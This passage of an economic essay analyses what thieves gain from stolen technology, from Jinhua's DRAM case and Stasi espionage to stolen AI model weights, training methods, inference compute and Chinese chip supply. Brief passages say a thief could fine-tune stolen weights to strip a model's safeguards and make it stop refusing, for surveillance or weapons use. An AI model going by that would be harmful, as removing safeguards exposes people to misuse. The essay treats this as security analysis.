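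Jinhua nevertheless lost its chance in memory chips. *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu, 2022) relayed a report that Huawei engineers were helping to restart Jinhua's factory and refit it for logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT only one to achieve mass production* indicates that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was still the only Chinese firm making DRAM in volume as of 2026.

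Micron's clearest loss came from a countersuit. In January 2018 UMC sued it for patent infringement in Fuzhou, the capital of Jinhua's home province. eeNews Europe's *US ban set to thwart Chinese DRAM entry* reports that the court temporarily banned Micron from selling 26 types of memory chip in China. The harm from the stolen files is harder to estimate, because the factory meant to benefit from them never became a serious competitor.

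Given the acquittal, we can't treat Jinhua as a proven thief that failed. The case is better evidence of how much a DRAM producer depends on equipment. Without the machines, a company with DRAM know-how would have been stuck in 2018 whether it had stolen the know-how, licensed it or worked it out alone. We also don't know whether Jinhua would have made money with the machines, since inexperienced DRAM producers can lose a great deal.

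### East Germany's spies

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson (2020) measured how espionage affected a whole economy. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the information its informants sent. Glitz and Meyersson linked each item from 1970 to 1989 to the industrial sector it concerned, then compared sectors that received a lot of information with sectors that received little.

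Glitz and Meyersson measured success by total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If two factories have the same workers and machines, and one makes 1,000 radios a day while the other makes 800, the first is 25% more productive. They calculated this gap between West and East Germany for each branch of industry, and tested whether it narrowed after East Germany received more stolen information.

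One study estimates that, without East German spying, the average productivity gap between West and East German industry would have been larger at the end of the Cold War, though East German industry still remained far less productive. Most of the benefit came from a fairly small number of high-quality stolen items, and the effect was strongest in industries where East Germany was already closest to the West German level. This fits the idea that a thief needs complementary assets, because an industry near the frontier is more likely to have engineers who can understand a stolen document and the machines needed to use it.

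The study also found signs that espionage displaced some of East Germany's own research. The same engineers can either copy a Western process or try to invent a better one, and copying can look like the better choice to a planner. But like a firm that has given up research, the country may later become a poor judge of what it steals, and it can't overtake a rival by copying it.

Spies don't choose their targets at random. If the East German government sent them after technology for industries in which it was already investing heavily, some of the improvement would have come from the investment. Glitz and Meyersson's main result held in many versions of the analysis, including some that allowed for other ways technology could have reached the East. The productivity figures are less certain than they would be for two market economies, because East German officials set the prices.

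East Germany mostly wanted the technology for its own production, so what it gained depended largely on whether it could get the equipment. Western governments restricted exports of advanced machinery to the Soviet bloc through a body called CoCom, so the Stasi smuggled machines as well as stealing documents. In 1988 the state-owned company Carl Zeiss Jena presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce it. Japanese companies were already selling such chips in large numbers.

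The embargo probably contributed to this failure. A smuggled machine costs more than a legal one, and its manufacturer won't send anyone to install or repair it. But the embargo was in force for all twenty years of the data, so we can't compare the results with a period without it. Shortages and bad planning held back many East German products that had nothing to do with microchips, and they could have caused this failure too.

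### Weapons that are hard to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that stolen plans are much less useful for modern weapons than they would have been a century ago. Their first reason is that modern weapons are more complex. The F-4 Phantom, an American fighter of the late 1950s, had about a thousand lines of software, while the F-22, which entered service in 2005, has well over a million. When so many parts affect one another, a small change in one can cause problems elsewhere that engineers often discover only by testing.

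As a result, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit and spread across whole teams. A drawing gives the shape of a turbine blade but may not explain how to cast it without flaws or why the designers rejected an earlier shape. Gilli and Gilli also argue that the industrial base has become more specialized. At the start of the twentieth century, a country with good steelworks and shipyards could build a modern warship. Today even an advanced civilian industry may lack the skills and test facilities needed for a stealth fighter. A country has to develop most of these itself before it can use the plans, so it loses much of the advantage of copying.

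Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to match a rival's weapon. Britain's HMS Dreadnought, completed in 1906, made existing battleships obsolete, but Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about twelve years after the F-22, despite extensive Chinese spying on American aircraft programmes, and Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior, particularly in its engines.

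The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, while China in the 1990s was far behind the United States in aviation and would have needed a long time to copy even a simpler aircraft.

A more important reply is that, to judge whether China gained from the theft, we should compare the J-20 with what China would have built without stolen information, and when, rather than with the F-22. An air force benefits from having a better fighter than it otherwise could, even if that fighter isn't the best in the world. It may also make up for lower quality with numbers. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s before ending production, and by most estimates China now has more J-20s than that.

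Historians have tried to estimate how much time spies saved the Soviet Union in building an atomic bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) concludes that without them the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later. The spies couldn't save more time because the Soviet Union still needed uranium, which it was short of at first, and reactors and factories to produce the plutonium.

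Gilli and Gilli could reply that a bomb of the 1940s was far simpler than a modern fighter. They are probably right that plans alone would not let most countries build an F-22. But we can't tell from their evidence how much time the plans saved China, and saving two or three years in an arms race may be worth the cost of a spy.

### What a state can do that a firm cannot

Access to a country's market is another asset an innovator may need, and the government controls it. By barring both imports and foreign-owned factories, the government can force the innovator to license a local firm. Teece notes that the innovator may accept a poor offer because it would otherwise earn nothing from that market.

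Suppose an innovator could earn $40 million a year by selling its product directly in a country. The government closes the market to the innovator, and a less efficient local firm that could earn $30 million a year offers $5 million a year for a licence. The innovator accepts, and the local firm keeps $25 million. If the local firm had stolen the technology instead, it would keep the whole $30 million, only $5 million more, because closing the market had already secured most of the profit. Theft would be worth much more if the innovator refused to license at any price, perhaps because it feared creating a competitor.

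Governments have several less drastic ways to favour local firms. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises the US Congress. Its *Tools to Address U.S.-China Economic Challenges* (2019) accuses China of using subsidies, tariffs, limits on foreign ownership, technical standards and local content rules, as well as theft and forced technology transfer. China's wind industry had grown up under local content rules, which required wind farms to use Chinese-made components. In 2011 Goldwind installed 3,600 megawatts of turbines in China, while Vestas, the most successful foreign company there, installed 660. Such rules gave Chinese turbine makers customers at home whether or not their technology was their own. They may also have harmed the country's electricity users by making turbines more expensive or less reliable.

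A government can also wait longer for a profit than most investors can. Suppose a chip factory will lose $100 million a year for five years and then earn $150 million a year for ten. An investor who wants a 20% annual return would value the profits at about $250 million today and the losses at about $300 million, so he would not build it. A government that borrows at 5% would value the profits at about $910 million and the losses at about $430 million, so it would build it. A thief often has to wait through early losses like these, because he starts with a good design but very little experience of making it.

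Some Chinese wind companies had patient owners of this kind. A commentator in Recharge (2011) said these companies "can sustain losses for longer" because they belonged to state-owned groups that made profits in other businesses.

CXMT, the memory maker that succeeded where Jinhua failed, lost 6.84 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2024 and 5.98 billion in the same months of 2025. It then earned 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, as demand from AI data centres helped to cause a shortage of memory chips, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026) puts CXMT's share of the world DRAM market at 10% in the second quarter of 2026, the fourth largest.

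South Korean prosecutors believe that stolen technology helped CXMT get this far. Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) reports that they indicted ten people, including a former Samsung executive. The prosecutors allege that one person copied out Samsung's manufacturing process by hand. According to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*, they also claim that CXMT's materials match Samsung's by 98.2%, and estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in revenue in 2024. These are accusations, and a close match between documents doesn't show how much of CXMT's success depended on Samsung's.

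If the accusations are true, CXMT is probably the best recent example of a firm with patient backers profiting from stolen industrial technology. Luck also played a large part, since nobody could have planned in 2016 for the memory shortage of 2026. The United States put Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 but not CXMT, which therefore had several more years to buy foreign equipment and learn to use it.

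Jinhua was backed by the same state. Its owners could have covered its losses for years, and a Chinese court had already restricted Micron's sales in China. But the Chinese government controlled access only to its own market, while the United States controlled the supply of the machines. The United States has since used the same kind of power against Chinese AI developers by restricting exports of advanced chips.

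## What a thief of AI technology gets and still lacks

A thief who breaks into an AI company might take the weights of a finished model or the methods its researchers used to make it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, that the two are valuable in different ways. Weights give the thief a capability he can use at once. He can't run a method, or algorithmic insight, but it can improve every model he trains afterwards. He still needs computing power, data and engineers to train those models.

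### Stolen weights

A thief with the weights can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data so that it does some task better or stops refusing certain requests.

The thief's advantage is short-lived, because he could soon get an equally good model for free. Many developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them about four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. A thief who takes a closed model's weights on the day it goes on sale is therefore ahead of the free models for about four months, or about seven if he takes them three months before the release. As with China's J-20, the fair comparison is with what the thief would have had without stealing, which here is the best free model.

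Weights also reveal only part of how the developer made them. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee says that they show the model's architecture, meaning how its parts connect, and little else. They don't include the training data or a record of failed experiments. People who download open-weight models lawfully have the same problem. Mozilla examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. Like the petrochemical licensee who had a sample of the catalyst but could not make more, both thieves and lawful downloaders have the product without the full method for making it.

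Banerjee allows one exception. If a company trained a model on its own internal documents, a thief might get the model to repeat trade secrets. A reader of the post who, like Banerjee, gave no evidence doubted that current models' training data contain such secrets, but thought that a thief might learn something about the data from the weights.

In 2023 the weights of a leading model, Meta's Llama, leaked. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began offering the model to researchers who applied for it, a downloadable copy appeared on the message board 4chan. *Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) treats the leak as a natural experiment. Within a month, outsiders had adapted Llama to follow instructions and shrunk it to run on users' own devices. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.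 A leaked Google memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold its lead against such competition, but customers continued to adopt the closed models.

The leak probably explains only part of that 30%. Meta was already giving the weights to approved researchers, and in July 2023 it released a successor, Llama 2, that most companies could use freely. Most of these groups were improving a model they could not have afforded to train themselves, so for a better starting point they had to wait until Meta or somebody else trained one.

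### Stolen methods

Many algorithmic insights save computing power. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

A saving of this kind multiplies whatever computing power its user already has. If a stolen method makes training three times as efficient, it is worth another 200,000 chips to a developer with 100,000, another 2,000 to a group with 1,000, and nothing to someone with none, unless they can sell it.

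The Chinese developer DeepSeek helps show how far good methods can replace equipment. It matched leading American models on several tests and reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run. But that figure left out earlier experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of about $1.6 billion for the company's servers.

A thief needs much less training compute to use a method that improves a finished model than to use one for the original training of a large model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Someone who stole this technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model he trained afterwards more useful. Today a thief could apply a new technique of this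 sort to an open-weight model, and might need only a small team.

An insight loses its value when a better method replaces it or when other people discover it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Their account of value is based on reasoning, and they don't try to measure what any particular theft would be worth.

They also point out that a thief who can't use an insight could sell it to someone better equipped. He would then face the problem Arrow described, that a buyer can't judge a secret before hearing it. Weights should be easier to sell, because the thief can let a buyer try the model before handing over the file.

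### How well secrecy protects AI developers

In 2024, Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's framework to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. They mainly argue that neither patents nor secrecy will keep new firms out for long, but that established firms will dominate anyway because they control the complementary assets. Looking at appropriability alone, however, they conclude for now that the pioneers have a tight regime.

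AI developers protect their technology by keeping the weights and training data secret, and craft knowledge that stays with experienced staff also makes it hard to copy. Azoulay and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as engineers become less scarce and change jobs. Their conclusion that the technology is protected isn't based on patents. Google researchers openly described the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and much AI research may be too abstract to patent.

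The two statements could both be true if the regime is tight now but will loosen. I think the distinction between copying a model and matching it explains more, though both explanations may be right.

AI developers can build a model comparable to a rival's without seeing the rival's weights, much as a drug company can develop another drug in the same class as a rival's patented molecule. The four-month gap suggests that many have done so. The regime is tight for the weights of each model but much looser for the general knowledge of how to make one. The Llama leak doesn't show that weights are always hard to protect, because Meta had given them to many outsiders. A company that shares its weights with nobody may keep them secret much longer.

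Stolen methods therefore mostly save a thief time. If rivals would have worked out a method within six months anyway, stealing it gains him six months at most.

### The six complementary assets

Azoulay and colleagues list six assets that the maker of a foundation model needs. They describe the important ones as specialized, but Teece's test gives a more mixed result.

| Asset | Kind | With stolen weights | With stolen methods |
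|---|---|---|---|
| Computing environment for training | Chips are generic but scarce; software tuned to one developer's methods is cospecialized | Can do without, except for fine-tuning | Must buy or rent the chips and build or steal the software |
| Serving the model to users | Data centres are generic; a popular browser or messaging app is specialized | Can build a small private service | Needs it once he has trained a model |
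| Safety and governance | General procedures are generic; tests and filters for one model are specialized | Can do without in private use; must build it for cautious customers | The same |
| Benchmarks (standard tests of performance) | Public ones are generic; a developer's private tests are specialized | Can do without | Can use public ones; must build the rest |
| Non-public training data | Mostly generic, but scarce | Can do without, because the model has already learned from it | Must buy, collect or steal it |
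| Data from users | Cospecialized | Can do without until he wants to improve the model | Must attract users first |

Training data is another generic asset that can be hard to get. A private archive of scientific papers could help to train almost any model, so it isn't tied to one innovation, but it may have only one owner. Azoulay and colleagues expect that if the law requires developers to license copyrighted material, only rich developers will be able to afford enough of it. A thief who ignores copyright avoids that cost, at least while the courts can't reach him.

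Data from users is harder to replace. When people correct a model's answers, its developer can use the corrections to improve it, and the better model may attract more users. The corrections are most useful for improving that model and its successors, so the model and the data depend on each other. A thief who has the weights benefits from past corrections but not from later ones. Azoulay and colleagues think it is too early to say how large an advantage user data will give developers.

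Benchmarks look like the weakest item on the list, since a published test helps rivals as much as the company that paid for it. Some safety work is built into the weights, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The rest, including audits and complaint handling, stays with the developer. This remaining work would matter more to a seller if governments imposed strict safety rules.

### Engineers, customers and accountability

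Engineers are another general-purpose asset in short supply. Much of their skill is in choosing settings by experience and working out why a training run has gone wrong. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with genetic engineering, which for years spread slowly because newcomers had to learn it by working alongside the pioneers. Written records can help people learn these skills. In 2022 Meta published the logbooks from training an earlier model, OPT, which record the many steps its staff took. A thief might learn more from such a log than from a description of the final method, because he could see from it what not to try. A thief who has stolen weights and only wants to run them needs far fewer engineers.

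Finding customers is a separate problem, even for a company with a lawful model and plenty of money. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, points out that Meta has no cloud business or corporate sales force to sell it. EMI had the same trouble with its scanner, though Meta at least reaches billions of people through its apps.

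A business that buys access to a model usually wants a contract that says how the seller will handle the customer's data and who pays if something goes wrong. A seller of stolen weights can't easily make such promises, because a court might close the service and the customer would struggle to sue for damages. The seller also can't provide updates without training improvements or stealing again, and Banerjee notes that a second theft may be harder because the victim will have tightened its security.

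Besides a contract, some customers need what Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, call "accountability assets", meaning whatever lets an organisation check an AI system's output, defend it and name somebody responsible for it. These assets matter most when output is hard to check and responsibility hard to pass on. A programmer can often test a piece of code in minutes, so he may not care much who supplied the model that wrote it. An auditor has to defend a set of accounts later, perhaps in court, and would need records of how the model reached its figures.

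Hydari and Muzaffar support this theory with worked examples rather than data. AI developers, like thieves, don't usually sign audits, so both depend on professionals to take responsibility for them. But an accountant can choose among several lawful models and has little reason to risk losing a licence by using a stolen one.

### What had happened by late 2026

Azoulay and colleagues predicted that a few firms would dominate foundation models and confine newcomers mostly to building applications. The prediction has held up well when measured by revenue but poorly when measured by use.

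Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies split 70% of what businesses spent on AI coding tools. The market may not stay that way. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the total a year earlier, and shares can change quickly in a market growing that fast. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.)

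Better evidence comes from services that let programmers use many companies' models through one account. These services count tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. On one of them, OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 73% of tokens in the week of 9 November, up from 31% in early December 2025, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026). On a similar service run by Vercel, a cloud company, open-weight models had 29% of tokens and less than 4% of spending in June, according to *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August they had 56% of tokens and 14% of spending.

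The August figures imply that customers paid about eight times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight models, and the OpenRouter figures give a similar ratio. Neither service represents the whole market, and customers may use the two kinds of model for different work.

Newcomers also build foundation models, not just applications. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, makes its own. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports that DeepSeek rose from under 1% of the tokens on Vercel's service in April to second place in July, behind only Anthropic. It did so by charging low prices, so its share of revenue was probably much smaller.

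Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind, but doubted it would keep giving them away. Meta has since withheld the weights of one model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published those of another, Muse Spark Open. Because of DeepSeek's rise, open models no longer depend on Meta's decision.

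Closed models may earn more because their owners have better complementary assets, as the theory says, or because the models are better. On 1 September, the top four models in a ranking that Mozilla reproduced were closed, and the next four were open. Which explanation is right matters to a thief, who would get the model's quality by stealing the weights but would not get the owner's sales force or a contract that customers trust.

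### Selling access to a stolen model

Banerjee argues that a thief would not profit from selling public access to stolen weights. If the model is already on sale, customers can get it from its owner, so the thief must charge less. A state such as Russia has fewer chips than OpenAI and fewer customers over whom to spread its costs, so it could not compete on price. If the model is not yet on sale and offers unusually good value, the thief might win customers for a while. Banerjee expects the owner to then release its best model and win those customers back.

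The premise about price is doubtful, because an owner's price has to cover more than the cost of running the model. Suppose the owner charges $5 per million tokens, of which $1 pays for running the model and the rest goes towards research, training and profit. The thief doesn't have to pay for the research or training. Even if running the model costs him $3 per million tokens, he can charge $4 and make a profit of $1.

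The owner could drive him out by cutting its price below $3, but, as with the thief who had a small plant, that might cost more than tolerating him. If the owner sells 100 million units a month and the thief sells one million, his sales cost it about $4 million a month, while the price cut would cost it more than $200 million unless it brought in many new customers. The cut pays only if the thief can take more than half the market. His sales are limited by the number of chips he has and the number of customers willing to buy from him.

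Banerjee's premise about scale also depends on who the thief is. It fits Russia better than a large cloud company or a state with its own big data centres. An owner that holds back a model because it is dangerous or unfinished may also not want to rush its release. Banerjee concedes that company bureaucracy might cause delay.

However, competition from open-weight models supports his conclusion. Patience argues that these models limit what closed developers can charge even without winning much of the market. OpenRouter counts 131 companies that run models for customers, often several for the same model. The average price per token on its service fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, though part of that fall must reflect customers moving to cheaper models. Most of these companies do lawfully what the thief would do, selling access to models that somebody else paid to train.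 He could offer a closed model that they can't, but they can sign contracts and rent data centres openly.

A thief who sells to the public also risks exposure. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The developer could then type the phrase into a suspicious service to check whether it was running the developer's model. This wouldn't work against a thief who kept the model private, or against a new model trained with stolen methods.

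Banerjee is also unsure that a thief could get much from a foreign government. He imagines a price of $100 million or more, but doubts that the weights would be worth that much when free models are only a few months behind and a buyer would learn so little from the weights about how to make the next model. Customers pay more for closed models, which suggests that a few months' lead can be worth a good deal to some buyers, though part of that premium pays for service and contracts.

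He sees more value in an unreleased model that the thief uses for his own AI research. His example is a model that makes its owner's research five times as fast. The thief would probably gain less. Suppose a project takes five months of researchers' work and five months of waiting for training runs, and the model shortens only the researchers' work, from five months to one. The owner then finishes in six months instead of ten. A thief with fewer chips might wait ten months for the same runs, so he would finish in eleven months instead of fifteen.

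Misuse is Banerjee's other important exception. A thief could remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, then use it for surveillance or weapons development. He wouldn't need customers, contracts or a competitive price. He would still need data about the people he wanted to watch, or materials and a laboratory to make a weapon.

### What each theft requires

Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too, so the table includes that case.

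| Stolen item | Needed for private use | Also needed to make money from it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model on sale | Inference compute and a few engineers | More inference compute, customers who will accept weak contracts and few updates, and safety from the courts |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Inference compute and a few engineers; for AI research, also training compute and researchers | The same, with enough capacity to sell before the owner's release |
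| A method for training new models | Training compute, data and experienced engineers, then inference compute | Customers, contracts and safety testing, or a buyer who will pay for the secret |
| A method for improving finished models | An open-weight or stolen model, some data, a modest amount of training compute and engineers | Customers, contracts and safety testing, or a buyer who will pay for the secret |
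| Weights and methods together | Inference compute at first; training compute, data and engineers for the next model | Customers, contracts and safety from the courts, but the thief can make his own updates |

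## Computing power and chip supply as the limit on a thief

The thief's supply of chips decides how much work a stolen model can do, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the amounts.

### What running a stolen model takes

A language model writes one token at a time, using the numbers in its weights, called parameters. For each parameter it uses, the chips perform about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and these are called the active parameters. A model with P active parameters therefore needs about 2P operations per token.

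An illustrative model with 200 billion active parameters needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If each chip delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it can generate 750 tokens a second, and 100,000 chips can generate 75 million. That chip speed is about 30% of the theoretical peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, in a common number format. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads, a thief with 100,000 chips can run 1.5 million copies at once.

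The same number of copies finishes fewer tasks if each task takes more tokens. If a task takes 100,000 tokens, one copy finishes it in about 33 minutes, and all the copies together finish about 65 million tasks a day. If the model has to reason for ten times as long, a copy takes five and a half hours per task and the daily total falls to 6.5 million. To finish 65 million a day again, the thief would need a million chips.

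Real output would probably be lower, because the chips also have to read the weights from memory. At one byte per parameter, the active part of this model is 200 gigabytes. The Ascend 950DT, the best AI chip of 2026 from China's Huawei, reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, according to a September 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing. Each chip therefore adds enough speed for about 20 passes through the active weights every second. If each pass produced a token for only one copy, that would mean 20 tokens a second per chip instead of 750.

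Operators get around this by serving dozens of copies with each pass. But the chips must also store a record of the text each copy has handled so far and reread it for each new token. On long tasks these records fill the memory, so fewer copies can share a pass. Copies that use different parts of the model also share less of the reading.

The thief also needs enough memory to hold the whole file, including the inactive parameters. A two-terabyte file would take up 14 of Huawei's chips, which hold 144 gigabytes each, and running a copy would take more memory.

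Software matters almost as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia equipment produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Both programs are public, so a thief could choose the faster one, but the owner may have a private version tuned to its own model.

### Does costlier running make stolen weights less valuable?

Developers can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a shift towards longer reasoning makes stolen weights less valuable. He imagined a case in which training stayed at about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, while the computing power used for each task grew a hundredfold.

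By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times the inference compute improves a model about as much as five times the training compute, so a hundredfold increase is worth about 25 times the training compute. A thief doesn't get that improvement by copying the model's file, because it comes from compute used each time the model runs. The thief saves the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says has been falling by a factor of about four every year. He still has to pay for the extra inference compute, and if each copy uses a hundred times as much, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies.

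Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and running it for a year costs $500 million. Stealing the weights saves a thief two-thirds of the total cost for the first year. If longer reasoning raises the running cost to $5 billion a year, the theft saves only a sixth.

But the theft saves $1 billion in either case. Higher running costs mean fewer thieves can afford to use the weights at scale, but they can make good weights more valuable to a thief who already has the chips. If the best free model would cost twice as much to run for the same work, using the stolen one saves him $500 million a year in the first case and $5 billion a year in the second.

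Ord (2025) later softened the claim. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an October 2025 report for the research organisation GovAI, he wrote that securing the weights would become only "somewhat" less valuable. He added that some kinds of misuse could become easier, because someone who cares about only a few tasks can spend heavily on each and get good results from a weaker model.

He also thought the effects would be less clear if developers used the extra reasoning during training. A developer can have a model work on problems at length, keep the best solutions and train the next model on them. The new weights then contain some of what the expensive reasoning produced, and a thief who steals them gets that without paying for the computation.

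Running costs may also not stay high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It responds to a different post by Ord and doesn't discuss theft, but the estimate bears directly on his argument. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. In one comparison on a mathematics test, an April 2025 model needed about 43 million tokens to reach a score that a December 2025 model reached with about 5 million. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

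A thief with one stolen model would get only part of this saving. Better chips and serving software would make it cheaper to run, but much of the fall in cost comes from newer models that reach the same result with fewer parameters or fewer tokens. To benefit from those, he would have to train a smaller model, steal again or switch to somebody else's model. By then, an open-weight model might do the same work for less. Epoch AI also warns that small models copied from larger ones can be brittle, and that the tests may make the fall in cost look faster than it is.

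### Many copies, or one expensive answer

The earlier arithmetic implies that a thief with 1,000 chips could produce about 65 billion tokens a day. That is too few for a large public service, because ten million customers using 20,000 tokens a day each would need 200 billion.

A problem that took a billion tokens would occupy all of these chips for only 22 minutes if the thief could divide the work among 15,000 copies. At a running cost of $3 per million tokens, he would spend $3,000, which would matter little if the answer were worth a million dollars to him.

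This works only for some problems. One copy working alone at 50 tokens a second would need about 231 days to produce a billion tokens, so the steps can't all depend on the ones before them. It also helps if the thief can check the answer, as he can with a computer program that either runs or fails. Ord notes that many ways of using extra inference stop improving the results after a point. Spending 100,000 times as much to run an older model may achieve little unless researchers have found a way to use the extra inference.

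Chip shortages therefore limit a thief who wants to run a stolen model as a workforce much more than one who wants a few answers from it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the United States' main advantage is the number of AI workers it could run, perhaps ten times as many as China even if the two countries' models were equally good.

### The suppliers behind a chip

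A thief who wants to run millions of copies and can't buy enough chips has to have more made. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the AI chips that Nvidia designs, and SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes most of the newest ones that Huawei designs. TSMC's process for Nvidia's latest chips fits about 224 million transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into a square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million.

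The difference comes mainly from lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. China can't buy them, so SMIC uses an older kind that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. These machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower, and each extra step can introduce a fault.

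Manufacturing faults ruin a larger share of AI chips because the pieces of silicon are large. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. If faults were equally common, only about 12% of pieces measuring 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei's previous AI chip used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. At the fault rate in the example, that change would raise the share of working pieces from about 18% to 35%. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller.

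An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM chips placed beside the processor. Nvidia gets its HBM from Micron and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Huawei's main Chinese supplier is CXMT, which South Korean prosecutors say benefited from a process stolen from Samsung. If they are right, stolen technology is now helping to make the chips that a thief of AI models would need.

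Finally, the chips need electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. By the earlier calculation, this site could run about 1.2 million copies of the illustrative model, though Huawei's weaker software would reduce the number. The site has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American AI data centre.

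Like the chips themselves, most of these assets are generic but scarce.

### China's supply in late 2026

American officials describe China as determined to get chips by any available route. A congressional commission found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's best chips but that export controls keep it behind (Stan, *US report*, 2026). In November, a House of Representatives committee alleged that China uses smuggling and large-scale fraud as well as legal purchases. The committee concluded that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", from chips to applications (ChinaTechNews, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, 2026). Both bodies take part in the American debate over export controls, so independent estimates of China's supply are a useful check.

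Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's are much faster. Measured in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's on-paper speed with the H100's, Huawei's output is about 880,000 and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign memory:

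| Huawei chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind of memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Chinese firms built up the stockpile in late 2024, shortly before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. The split in the table is uncertain, especially the smuggling figures.

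Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by less at generating tokens than at training, because generating tokens depends more on memory speed. Huawei's 950DT probably costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300 and reads memory about half as fast, so a dollar buys about the same memory speed from either company. But Nvidia's chip does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar, which matters more for training. So a thief who had to rely on Huawei would be better placed to run a stolen model than to train the next one.

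Training on Huawei's chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them and, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to get a training run to finish. By April 2026, DeepSeek had adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* notes that the chips reportedly did some of V4's training too, but that Huawei did not say which stage.

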